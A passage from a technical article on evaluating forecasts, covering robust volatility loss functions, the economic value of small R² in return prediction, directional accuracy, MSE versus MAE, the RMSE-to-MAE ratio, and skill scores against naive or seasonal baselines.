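Many assets have no reliable intraday prices. Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, found that whether squared daily returns can still show which of two forecasts is better depends on the loss function used to score the errors. He calls a loss function robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way, on average, whether we use the true variance or any unbiased substitute for it.

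Squared error is robust. If $h_t$ is the variance forecast, then

$$E[(r_t^2-h_t)^2]=E[(r_t^2-\sigma_t^2)^2]+E[(\sigma_t^2-h_t)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the noise in the squared return. It adds the same amount to the MSE of every forecast, so it does not change their ranking. R² therefore also ranks volatility forecasts correctly on average, even when its level is far too low.

MAE is not robust, because the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the squared return, which for normal shocks is 0.45 times the true variance. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.97, while a forecast of 0.45 has one of 0.86. Researchers had often used absolute errors to stop a few extreme days from dominating their results, but doing so would favour a forecaster who reported less than half of the true variance. Patton calculates that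 the best forecast is also wrong under other common measures. It is 0.64 times the true variance if we compare standard deviations by squared error, and three times the true variance if we square the error as a proportion of the forecast. These distortions almost disappear when five-minute realized variance replaces the squared return.

Many losses are robust, but only one besides squared error is in wide use. It is called QLIKE, and for a measured variance $\hat\sigma^2$ we can write it as

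$$\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{h}-\log\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{h}-1$$

Patton proves that squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between forecast and measurement, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio. Under QLIKE, a forecast that is 20% too low adds the same loss on a calm day as on a turbulent one, so turbulent periods do not dominate the average as they do in R². QLIKE also penalises a forecast of half the true variance more than a forecast of double.

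Every robust loss ranks the true variance first, but two robust losses can rank a pair of flawed forecasts differently, so an analyst still has to decide which errors matter most. Patton compared two forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns over 2,500 days. One was the average squared return over the last 60 days, and the other was RiskMetrics, a weighted average that gives recent days more influence. RiskMetrics scored better under QLIKE, and the difference was significant with all three intraday measures of variance. The 60-day average scored slightly better under MSE, though that difference could have been chance. In *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020) object to relying only on robust losses because two of them can produce completely contradictory rankings.

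### What a small R-squared is worth to an investor

Forecasts of returns also score low, but better measurement doesn't raise their scores. Andersen and Bollerslev point out that shorter intervals make estimates of variance more precise, but only more years of data do the same for the expected return. There is also an economic reason to expect even the best forecasts to score low. Hamilton explains on Econbrowser that if investors knew a share index at 1800 was headed for 1900 next month, they would buy now and push the price up at once. Next month's change would then mostly reflect news that nobody had yet.

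How much is a small score worth, then? Campbell and Thompson compare an investor who knows only the average return with one who also sees a predictor. Both care about the mean and variance of their portfolio over one period. Let $S$ be the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by its standard deviation, and let $\gamma$ measure the investor's aversion to risk. Without the predictor, the investor holds a fixed share of stocks and earns an average of $S^2/\gamma$ above the safe return. With it, the investor holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and earns

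$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

When R² and the squared Sharpe ratio, S², are both small, using the forecast raises the average return by a proportion of roughly $R^2/S^2$. R² should therefore be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, which is only 1.2% in monthly data since 1871. One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors, share prices relative to a ten-year average of company earnings, has a monthly R² of 0.43%. That is 36% of the squared Sharpe ratio, so using the predictor raises the average return by 36%. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, this is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

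The investor also takes more risk to get it. In this model the average variance of the portfolio rises by the same proportion as the average return, so the Sharpe ratio improves by only about 17%. Campbell and Thompson also tested a more realistic investor, who can't bet against stocks or borrow more than half of the portfolio's value. The benefit was then often about half a percentage point a year, before trading costs.

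By the same reasoning, a high score should arouse suspicion. A monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average return by more than ten, which Campbell and Thompson would call "too profitable to believe". Higher scores are more plausible over longer horizons because the squared Sharpe ratio also grows with the horizon. For annual returns, the squared Sharpe ratio is 11.8% and the same predictor has an R² of 7.9%.

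The formula assumes that the investor knows the predictor's true coefficient. When it has to be estimated, the Sharpe ratio is lower on new data than on the data used for fitting. In *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025) find that this gap is largest when a strategy combines many assets and many weak signals, and that more training data narrows it. An R² from fitting data would therefore overstate the benefit. But even a small gain in R² on new data can matter. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, the adaptive method's R² was only 0.006 higher than that of the best fixed window, and its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.33, compared with 0.30.

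### Directional accuracy

Many traders care less about R² than about how often a forecast gets the direction right. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, shows that under certain conditions one determines the other:

$$R^2=\lambda(2p-1)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of getting the direction right, and the baseline is a forecast of no change. The factor $\lambda$ depends on the distribution of returns. It is about 0.64 for normal returns with constant volatility, and Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

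Suppose the expected size of tomorrow's move is $M$. A forecaster who is right about the direction with probability $p$ should expect a move of $pM-(1-p)M$, or $(2p-1)M$, in the predicted direction. This forecast has the lowest expected squared error, and squaring it gives the $(2p-1)^2$ in the formula. Zhang assumes that forecasters make this optimal forecast, that they are no more likely to be right about large moves than small ones, and that past data help to predict the size of a move only through volatility.

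| Direction right | R² for the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 |
| 55% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.022 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

Zhang gives 55% to 60% as the usual range of directional accuracy in financial forecasting, so a respectable forecaster should expect an R² of about 0.01. R² easily becomes negative if the forecasts are too large. With 55% accuracy, the optimal forecast is a tenth of the expected size of the move. A forecaster who predicts the full expected size each day, with the same signs, has an R² of −0.44.

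Zhang checked the formula by simulation, combining artificial direction forecasts with real index returns. Even correctly scaled forecasts sometimes scored below zero, when the correct calls happened to fall on days with small moves. Forecasts that were larger when the direction was right scored well above the curve, but making them required knowing the actual direction in advance. Because the direction forecasts were artificial, the simulation confirms the algebra but does not show that real forecasters are equally accurate on large and small moves.

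### Profits with a tiny or negative score

A trader who buys or sells a fixed amount according to the sign of the forecast ignores its size. This trader would make the same trades and the same profit with the forecast whose R² is −0.44 as with the one whose R² is 0.006. A forecast with a negative R² can therefore be profitable, at least before costs.

Predicting the direction of most moves correctly doesn't guarantee a profit. A trader who calls nine moves of 1% correctly and one move of 10% incorrectly is right 90% of the time but loses money. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) argues that investors most need the right sign when large gains or losses are at stake, and it judges models by trading results instead of statistical accuracy.

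Trading results are hard to interpret as well, because shares tend to rise. In that study's test period, from 1981 to 2021, an investor who held the market earned 12.65% a year. Almost any strategy that usually owned shares would have made money, so a profit is evidence of forecasting skill only if it exceeds the profit from a strategy that needs no forecast.

Finance researchers now disagree over whether very complex models add anything to a simple rule for timing the stock market. Kelly, Malamud and others have reported that models that turn a few predictors into many random nonlinear combinations can time the market successfully. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) finds that these models time it about as well as the historical average return does. When trained on only twelve months of data, they may simply be picking up the tendency of recent returns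 to continue. Nagel (2025) links their success to a momentum strategy that adjusts for volatility, while Kelly and Malamud (2025) think strategies based on the predictors' volatility explain it better. The profits may be real under any of these explanations.

### Small positive scores by chance

If an R² of 0.4% can be valuable, researchers have reason to take very small scores seriously, but such scores are easy to get by luck. Suppose a predictor is unrelated to returns, but its forecasts vary as much as those of a correct model with an R² of 0.43%. Over 948 months, the length of Campbell and Thompson's test, its R² would average −0.43% with a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points, assuming independent returns with constant variance. It would be positive about 16% of the time. A researcher who tried 20 such predictors, unrelated to one another, would expect about three positive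 scores and have about a one in three chance of finding at least one as high as 0.43%.

*Foreign Signal Radar* (2025), which uses foreign signals to forecast daily returns on S&P 500 stocks, cites Campbell and Thompson in defence of its small scores. In an average quarter, the share of stocks with a positive R² ranged from 7.7% to 35.8% across four machine-learning methods, so the median stock had a negative score with every method. The study also reports that 56.2% of stocks had a positive score with at least one of the four methods, a higher figure because it counts the best of four attempts for each stock. If the methods succeeded independently of one another, the figure would be about 64%.

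One safeguard is to fix the tests before looking at the results. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, did this for five neural networks already trained on large collections of time series. The networks forecast returns on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the two share indexes, from 5 to 120 minutes ahead. Each received its input in four forms, which made 160 combinations of network, input, horizon and market. Upadhyay recorded the plan, though in a time-stamped local file and not a public registry, and then opened the test data once.

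The score was each forecast's MAE divided by the MAE of a no-change forecast. A combination succeeded if it reduced the error by at least 0.5% and the 95% confidence interval for its ratio was entirely below 1. None of the 160 combinations succeeded. The best ratio was 1.007, and every interval lay above 1. On later data, none of 120 combinations succeeded.

Upadhyay checked whether the networks had forecast the right directions but the wrong sizes, like the forecaster with an R² of −0.44. Upadhyay used earlier data and multiplied each set of forecasts by the factor that fitted best in hindsight. The ratios improved to between 0.9965 and 1.002, still short of the 0.5% threshold, and the rescaled forecasts contained almost no information about direction.

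With a less strict analysis, Upadhyay could have reported some successes. In simulated trading on the sign of each forecast, 7 of the 160 combinations made a statistically significant profit before costs, about as many as chance would produce. A sixth network, Kronos, seemed to have some skill at forecasting the Nasdaq a day ahead. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the outcomes (p = 0.015), and the result on the earlier data was similar. Trading one small contract on these forecasts earned $4,682, but always buying would have earned $13,587. On the next 119 days of data, the correlation was −0.01.

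Kronos passed both the correlation test and the trading test on the later S&P 500 data. Upadhyay did not claim this as a success because it was one of four secondary results, examined after the main test had failed.

The study cannot rule out a small advantage. Upadhyay planted artificial patterns in which each one-minute return tended to have the same sign as the last. When the sign repeated less than about 60% of the time, the test rarely detected the skill of even a forecaster who knew the pattern. For the simulated trades, the upper confidence limit on the profit exceeded trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P 500 ones, so some of those strategies could be profitable even if the study could not detect it.

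## Error size: what MSE and MAE add

R² has no units, so a baker who knows only that a sales forecast has an R² of 0.9 cannot work out how many spare loaves to bake. Since R² is 1 − MSE/variance, the size of the errors also depends on $s_y$, the standard deviation of the actual values:

$$RMSE=s_y\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

An R² of 0.9 means the RMSE is 0.32 times the standard deviation, $s_y$. For daily bread sales, that is an RMSE of 0.32 loaves if $s_y$ is 1 loaf and 32 loaves if $s_y$ is 100.

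If the errors are unbiased and roughly normal, and the baker accepts running out on one day in twenty, the reserve needs to be about 1.64 times the RMSE. That is half a loaf in the first case and 52 loaves in the second.

### What a table gains from both numbers

Because R² and MSE rank models identically on one test window, reporting both adds only the variance of the actual values, which is the same for every model. Readers can recover this variance by dividing the MSE by 1 − R², and if the result differs much from row to row, something is wrong with the table. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, report both scores for three models of obesity. The implied variances are 3.79, 3.78 and 3.79, so the scores are consistent.

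Some guides recommend measures that repeat information already in R². *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2020) suggests reporting at least six measures, including R², RMSE and "reduced RMSE". Reduced RMSE is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the data, so it equals 1 for a model that always predicts the mean. By the formula above, it equals $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

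It is easier to interpret than R², though, because it compares typical errors without squaring them.

| R² | RMSE as a fraction of $s_y$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

A model that explains half the variance (R² = 0.5) has an RMSE only 29% below that of a flat line at the mean. When R² is already close to 1, small gains reduce RMSE by a large proportion. For example, raising R² from 0.98 to 0.995 halves the RMSE.

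### Errors on standardised data

Machine-learning researchers often standardise a series before they forecast it. They subtract the mean of the training data, divide by its standard deviation, and report the MSE and MAE on the standardised scale. If the test window has the same mean and variance as the training data, R² is 1 minus the standardised MSE. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives a similar rule for RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the true values: a result near 1 means the forecast is about as good as predicting the mean.

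The rule fails for a trending series if the standard deviation comes from the training data. Monthly airline traffic had a standard deviation of 106 thousand passengers from 1949 to 1959, but 74 thousand in 1960. On data standardised using the 1949 to 1959 values, the seasonal naive forecast for 1960 has an MSE of 0.23, so the rule gives an R² of 0.77. Its actual R² is 0.54 against the test mean and 0.95 against the training mean. A forecast of the training mean has a standardised MSE of 4.5, although under the rule it should be about 1.

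Hewamalage and colleagues cite work by Chen and others showing that scaling errors by a single constant works comparatively poorly when a series is non-stationary. Standardising also removes the units. A reader can restore them by multiplying the standardised RMSE by the training standard deviation, but only if the paper reports that figure.

### Means and medians

MAE contains information that R² and MSE do not, because the forecast that minimises absolute error can differ from the one that minimises squared error. Suppose a baker forecasts the same number of loaves every day and considers raising the forecast by one. The absolute error falls by one loaf on each day when sales are higher than the forecast, and rises by one on every other day. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the total error as long as sales are higher than the forecast on more than half the days, so the best forecast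 is the median. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the total squared error is lowest at the mean, where the deviations above and below the forecast add up to the same amount.

If the distribution of sales is symmetric, the mean and median are the same. But suppose the bakery sells 20 loaves on nine days out of ten and 120 on the tenth, when a coach party arrives without warning. The mean is then 30 and the median is 20.

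| Forecast for every day | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 30 loaves (mean) | 18 | 900 |
| 20 loaves (median) | 10 | 1,000 |

A forecast of 20 loaves a day is exactly right on nine days out of ten, but a baker who used it to order flour for 100 days would order enough for 2,000 loaves and need enough for 3,000. For a spare part that sells on fewer than half of days, the forecast with the lowest MAE is zero, and a warehouse that followed it would never stock the part.

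The problem can be severe in a series with changing variance. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value was usually small but occasionally very large. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew exactly how the data were generated and always forecast the conditional mean. The "optimist" forecast 5 every day and the "pessimist" forecast 0.05. Gneiting reports the MSE and MAE. The R² column uses a variance of about 6.7, inferred from the errors of the two constant forecasts.

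| Forecaster | MSE | R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | −2.39 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | −0.13 | 0.96 |

The pessimist had the lowest MAE despite ignoring all the information. As in Patton's analysis of volatility forecasts, minimizing MAE requires forecasting the conditional median, which would have cut the statistician's MAE to 0.86.

Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the error measure in advance or say which quantity they want forecast, such as the mean or the median. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) likewise calls it incoherent to score forecasts by absolute error when the forecasters have reported means.

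Hewamalage and colleagues criticise published comparisons by MAE in which researchers trained their own model to minimise absolute error and all its competitors to minimise squared error. This gives their model an advantage that may have nothing to do with its design. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, which Hewamalage and colleagues also cite, found that using different measures for training and scoring made little difference to accuracy, and that with large samples most measures agreed on the best methods. The mismatch probably matters most when outcomes are very skewed, as in Gneiting's simulation.

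### When MAE and MSE disagree

MSE and MAE can rank two models in opposite orders even when nobody has confused means with medians. Suppose two models each make ten forecasts of the same outcomes, which have a variance of 36. Model A is off by 1 on nine forecasts and by 10 on the other, while Model B is off by 3 on all ten.

| Model | MAE | MSE | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
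| B | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Model A is better by MAE, and B is better by MSE and therefore by R². MAE and MSE disagree whenever A's one large miss is between 9 and 21. A is better on both measures if that miss is below 9, and B is better on both if it is above 21.

If every missing loaf costs the bakery the same, the total cost is proportional to MAE and A is the better model. B is better if large errors do disproportionate harm, for example if a power grid can absorb errors of 3 but an error of 10 causes a blackout.

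Chicco and colleagues predicted a numerical diagnosis code for 615 people, 540 of them healthy and the rest with hepatitis C, some of whom also had liver damage. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, linear regression had a higher R² than a decision tree (0.535 compared with 0.423), but the tree had a lower MAE (0.157 compared with 0.283). A likely explanation is that the tree gave most healthy people exactly the right code and was badly wrong about some of the patients, while the regression was slightly wrong about nearly everyone.

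Another way to choose between MSE and MAE is by the distribution of the errors. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, compares models by how probable they make the observed data. If errors are independent and normal with a constant variance $\sigma^2$, the probability of an error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$. Multiplying these terms over all observations gives $\exp(-SSE/2\sigma^2)$, so the model with the lowest MSE makes the data most probable. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the probability is proportional to $\exp(-|e|/b)$ for a constant $b$, and the model with the lowest MAE makes the data most probable.

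The debate over the two measures is about two centuries old. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared error is the better choice when errors are normally distributed. But he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often works better in practice, because real observations include outliers.

Hodson argues that if the evidence clearly favours one error distribution, reporting both measures is unnecessary and may confuse readers. That is good advice for a scientist who wants to know which model is more likely to be true. A baker choosing between A and B also needs to know what errors cost, which the error distribution does not determine. The argument also assumes that all errors come from the same distribution, so it justifies neither measure when the variance changes.

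### The ratio of RMSE to MAE

Reporting both measures has another benefit, because their ratio shows how uneven the errors are. Splitting the MSE into the squared average and the variance of the absolute errors gives an identity that *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017) uses to compare the two measures:

$$RMSE^2=MAE^2+\operatorname{Var}(|e|)$$

The RMSE is therefore never smaller than the MAE. They are equal when every error has the same size, as for model B. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is largest when a single forecast accounts for all the error, and it then equals the square root of the number of forecasts.

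These limits allow a simple check on published results. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026) applies it to a 2025 paper by Truong and Chou and finds that the RMSE is below the MAE on five data sets, which is impossible under the standard definitions. On one of them, the MAE is 57.99 and the RMSE is 6.95.

For unbiased normal errors, the ratio of RMSE to MAE is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. For Laplace errors it is about 1.41. Geary proposed the inverse ratio as a test of normality in his 1935 article *The Ratio of the Mean Deviation to the Standard Deviation*.

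*Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends reporting the ratio of RMSE to MAE as well, because it can show whether the errors have heavy or light tails. It finds MAE better for comparing models whose errors have heavy tails, and RMSE better when the tails are light. It also warns that RMSE and MAE alone can lead to wrong conclusions if the two models' errors have different kinds of distribution. This may apply to the hepatitis models, whose ratios were 3.5 for the decision tree and 1.8 for linear regression.

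A high ratio doesn't always mean that the errors have heavy tails at any given time. Suppose each error is normal, but its standard deviation $\sigma_t$ changes over time. The MAE depends on the average of $\sigma_t$ and the RMSE on the average of its square, so

$$\frac{RMSE}{MAE}=1.25\times\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_t^2)}}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_t)}$$

The fraction on the right is 1 if the variance is constant and larger otherwise. If the standard deviation is 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the tenth, the ratio is 2.2, even though the errors are normally distributed every day.

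Forecasts of New Zealand's economy show this effect. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, scored several models on the annual growth of output, measured every quarter. For goods-producing industries, the naive forecast had these errors, in percentage points:

| Period | RMSE | MAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
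| 1999–2024 | 5.54 | 3.06 | 1.81 |
| 2017–2019 | 1.51 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 2020–2022 | 14.52 | 11.13 | 1.30 |
| 2023–2024 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 1.29 |

The ratio of RMSE to MAE is close to 1.25 within each of the shorter periods, as it would be for normally distributed errors, though each period has only 7 to 12 quarters. Over the whole sample it is 1.81, mainly because errors were much larger during the pandemic. The twelve quarters of 2020–2022, out of about 100 forecasts, account for roughly 80% of the squared error and 44% of the absolute error, so they affect the MAE less than the RMSE but still substantially.

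Bias, by contrast, lowers the ratio. If every forecast is too low by a similar amount, the absolute errors are nearly equal and the ratio falls towards 1. The seasonal naive forecast of airline traffic in 1960 was too low every month, and its ratio is 1.06. A forecast with both bias and changing variance could have a ratio near the normal value of 1.25 by coincidence, so a ratio near 1.25 does not rule out either problem.

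### An absolute-error version of R-squared

An analyst who prefers absolute errors can still have a score with a maximum of 1:

$$1-\frac{\sum_t |y_t-f_t|}{\sum_t |y_t-m|}$$

Here $m$ is the median of the actual values. No constant has a smaller total absolute error than the median, so no constant forecast can score above zero. The same is true of R² when the baseline is the test mean.

The absolute score and R² are on different scales. In 1960 the median month had 461 thousand airline passengers, and the absolute deviations from it add up to 694 thousand. The seasonal naive forecast's absolute errors add up to 574 thousand, so its absolute score is 0.17, compared with an R² of 0.54. Part of the gap is because R² squares the ratio of the errors. The unsquared version, 1 − RMSE/$s_y$, is 0.32. The rest is because the forecast's errors are similar in size, while the baseline has a few very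 large ones in the summer, which squaring magnifies.

If the forecasts are unbiased and both errors and outcomes are normal, an R² of 0.9 corresponds to an absolute score of 0.68. Readers used to R² may mistake such a score for a poor result.

Extreme observations affect the absolute score less than they affect R², but it has the other weaknesses of a constant baseline. For a random walk of 250 values, the naive forecast has an absolute score of roughly 0.85, compared with an R² of 0.98. Both scores rise with the length of the window. Scaled errors such as MASE (mean absolute scaled error) avoid this by using a naive forecast as the baseline.

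### The case for R-squared as a standard measure

Chicco and colleagues think R² should be the standard measure for regression in every scientific field. Their main argument is that MSE, RMSE, MAE and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) have no upper limit, so a value of 0.7 could come from an excellent model or a poor one. They say an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model, whatever the range and distribution of the data. They give the example of two studies that predict depression, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 10, whose R² values could be compared even though their RMSEs could not.

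They are right that changing the units doesn't affect R². Dividing every depression score by ten also divides the RMSE by ten and leaves R² unchanged. But the two studies may also have different participants, and that can change R² even when the predictions are equally accurate. If the RMSE is 5 points on the longer scale in both studies, R² is 0.94 in a general population with a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.49 in a clinic where the patients are more alike and the standard deviation is 7 points.

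Most of the paper's examples compare R² with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. Unlike MSE and MAE, SMAPE has an upper limit, 200%, and it is converted to a score from 0 to 1. In one example, the outcomes are the numbers 1 to 100, and the model predicts them all perfectly except ten in a row, which it predicts as zero. The SMAPE score is 0.9 wherever the ten fall. R² is 0.995 if they are the smallest numbers, 0.63 if they are in the middle and −0.10 if they are the largest.

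This is a good argument against SMAPE, but not for preferring R² to MSE or MAE. MSE must rank the three cases in the same order as R², and MAE does too, rising from 0.55 to 5.55 and 9.55.

In another example, the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 1 every time. The SMAPE score is 0.88 and R² is −0.35, which Chicco and colleagues take as a correct warning that the model performed very poorly. But 1 is the median of the outcomes, so no other constant has a lower MAE. Predicting the mean, 1.43, would raise R² to zero but would never be exactly right. Whether the warning is correct depends on whether the user wanted to predict the mean or the median.

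They also suggest that R² is the most informative measure partly because three of the six measures (R², MSE and RMSE) ranked the three models in the same order on the hepatitis data. But by their own algebra, these three must give the same ranking on any data set, so their agreement adds no evidence.

They acknowledge that a negative R² does not show how bad a model is, since the score has no lower limit. They raise the same objection against MSE.

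*OLR-WA Online Regression with Weighted Average* (2023) uses R² as its evaluation metric because Chicco and colleagues recommend it. Hollyman and colleagues also cite them with approval in a forecasting paper, but its R² is the squared correlation, which Chicco and colleagues did not test.

Others disagree. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) reports that Li (2017) rejected both the correlation and R² as accuracy measures, calling them biased, insufficient or misleading. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends reading R² alongside MAE and RMSE because R² does not show the size of the errors.

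Chicco and colleagues give no time series examples, and time series are where R²'s shared upper limit helps least. If 0.8 counts as clearly very good, then Andersen and Bollerslev's exactly correct volatility forecast, which scores 0.025, would seem almost worthless, and repeating yesterday's level of the S&P 500, which scores 0.995, almost perfect. Yet neither forecast could be improved by much with the information available.

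## Replacing the constant with a baseline that suits the series

Yesterday's S&P 500 level has an R² close to 1 as a forecast of today's level because R² compares it with a flat line, which nobody would use to predict a share index. The comparison is more useful when the baseline is a forecast that people might have used. A skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the model's MSE to the baseline's MSE, can use any forecast as the baseline.

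### Converting R² into skill against another forecast

If a paper reports R² for both the model and a simple forecast, readers can calculate the skill themselves. For any forecast, 1 − R² is SSE divided by SST. On the same test window both forecasts have the same SST, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{SSE_m}{SSE_b}=1-\frac{1-R^2_m}{1-R^2_b}$$

$m$ stands for the model and $b$ for the baseline. If the naive forecast has an R² of 0.90, a model with 0.92 has a skill of 0.2, because its squared error is a fifth smaller than the naive forecast's. A model with 0.88 has a skill of −0.2.

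In the S&P 500 study by Sitaula and Opitz, the best single-layer LSTM had an average RMSE of 54.06 index points, compared with 53.16 for the naive forecast. Both forecasts look nearly perfect by R², at roughly 0.9944 for the LSTM and 0.9946 for the naive forecast. With the naive forecast as the baseline instead of a constant, the LSTM's skill is $1-(54.06/53.16)^2$, or about −0.03.

When both scores are close to one, calculating skill from the errors is safer than calculating it from published R² values, which are rounded. If a table gives 0.99 for both forecasts, each score could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, and the skill could be from −2 to 0.67.

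The forecast and its baseline should also use data up to the same date. The seasonal naive forecast of airline traffic for 1960, which was available in December 1959, has a skill of 0.76 against a baseline that repeats the December 1959 figure all year, but only 0.09 against one that forecasts each month with the previous month's figure. The second baseline uses up to eleven more months of data than the seasonal forecast.

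### Baselines for trends, seasons and persistence

In 1984 the econometrician Andrew Harvey proposed a version of R² for series with a trend:

$$R_D^2=1-\frac{SSE}{\sum_t(\Delta y_t-\overline{\Delta y})^2}$$

The baseline is a random walk with drift, which forecasts the last value plus the average change. For forecasts one period ahead, the R² measured against this baseline, $R_D^2$, is the same as the R² calculated on changes. Hamilton's regression for Treasury bonds has an R² of 0.992 in levels but an $R_D^2$ of 0.136.

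Harvey's seasonal version, $R_S^2$, replaces the overall average change with a separate average for each season. The baseline then accounts for patterns such as air traffic usually rising in June and falling in September. Harvey designed both measures for the data used to fit a model. On a test window, the averages should come from the training data, or the baseline will use information that was not available when the forecast was made. If the averages came from a test window of only twelve months, each month's average change would equal its actual change, and the denominator of $R_S^2$ would be zero.

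The choice between these baselines can change whether a model appears to have skill. For airline traffic in 1960, repeating the previous month's figure (the naive forecast) has an R² of 0.49. Adding the average change for that month from 1950 to 1959 (the seasonal random walk) raises R² to 0.84 and lowers the RMSE from 53 to 30 thousand passengers. A model that also used the latest month and had an R² of 0.80 would have a skill of 0.61 against the naive forecast and −0.25 against the seasonal random walk.

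Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the naive forecast as a baseline for series that behave like random walks, such as share prices and wind speed, and the seasonal naive forecast for series with clear seasons. They report regularly seeing clearly inappropriate baselines in papers at leading AI conferences and journals, including some papers that won prizes. In one of their examples, researchers compared long-range forecasts of seasonal series only with non-seasonal models.

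Meteorologists have long used skill scores of this kind. Allan Murphy considered several baselines in the 1988 paper where he also split R² into correlation, scale and bias. They included the average of the test period, a long-run average from earlier data, and a separate average for each part of the year. Meteorologists also commonly use the naive forecast, which they call persistence.

For a stationary series, whether the mean or the naive forecast is harder to beat depends on the correlation $\rho$ between one value and the next. Always forecasting the mean gives an MSE equal to the variance of the series, $\sigma^2$. The naive forecast's error is the difference between neighbouring values, which has a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the naive forecast beats the mean when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Moving the last value part of the way back to the mean does better still. The best such forecast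 is $\bar y+\rho(y_{t-1}-\bar y)$, with an MSE of $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$.

When $\rho$ is 0.5, the mean and the naive forecast are equally accurate, but the combination of the two has an MSE 25% lower. A complicated model with a skill of 0.25 against both would therefore be only as accurate as this simple combination.

The hydrologists' name for R², the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, comes from a paper that Nash and Sutcliffe published in 1970. In 1978 Garrick, Cunnane and Nash proposed replacing the overall mean with the average flow for the time of year:

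$$1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_{s(t)})^2}$$

Here $\bar y_{s(t)}$ is the average for the season of day $t$. In a snow-fed river, the seasonal cycle might account for 80% of the variance. A model with an efficiency of 0.85 would then have a seasonal skill of $1-0.15/0.20$, or 0.25, and one with an efficiency of 0.75 would have a seasonal skill of −0.25.

In 1980, Kitanidis and Bras used the last observed flow as the baseline. That suits forecasting tomorrow's flow at a gauge, but the seasonal average is a better baseline for a model that simulates flow from rainfall without taking gauge readings as input.

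### Measures that divide one error by another

Many forecasters report the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's without subtracting it from one. A ratio below 1 then means that the model did better. The economist Henri Theil's U, from 1966, is the oldest ratio in common use. For forecasts one period ahead,

$$U=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t-f_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

U is the model's RMSE divided by the naive forecast's RMSE, so the skill against the naive forecast is $1-U^2$. The LSTM in the S&P 500 study has a U of 1.017. Some programs first divide each forecast error by the previous value of the series, which gives a ratio of percentage errors and a somewhat different result.

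Theil had earlier used the letter U for another measure, which divides the RMSE by the sum of the root mean squares of the forecasts and the actual values. This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't compare the forecast with a naive one. The seasonal naive forecast of airline traffic in 1960 scores 0.055, which looks excellent mainly because passenger numbers are far from zero. If a paper reports "Theil's U" without a formula, the term could refer to either measure. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* lists the 1966 version alongside more recent measures such as MASE.

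Relative MAE is the model's MAE divided by the baseline's MAE on the same test window. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed taking the denominator from the training data instead. Their measure is the mean absolute scaled error:

$$MASE=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t |y_t-f_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

The top is the MAE of $n$ test forecasts, and the bottom is the naive forecast's MAE over the $T$ training values. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors:

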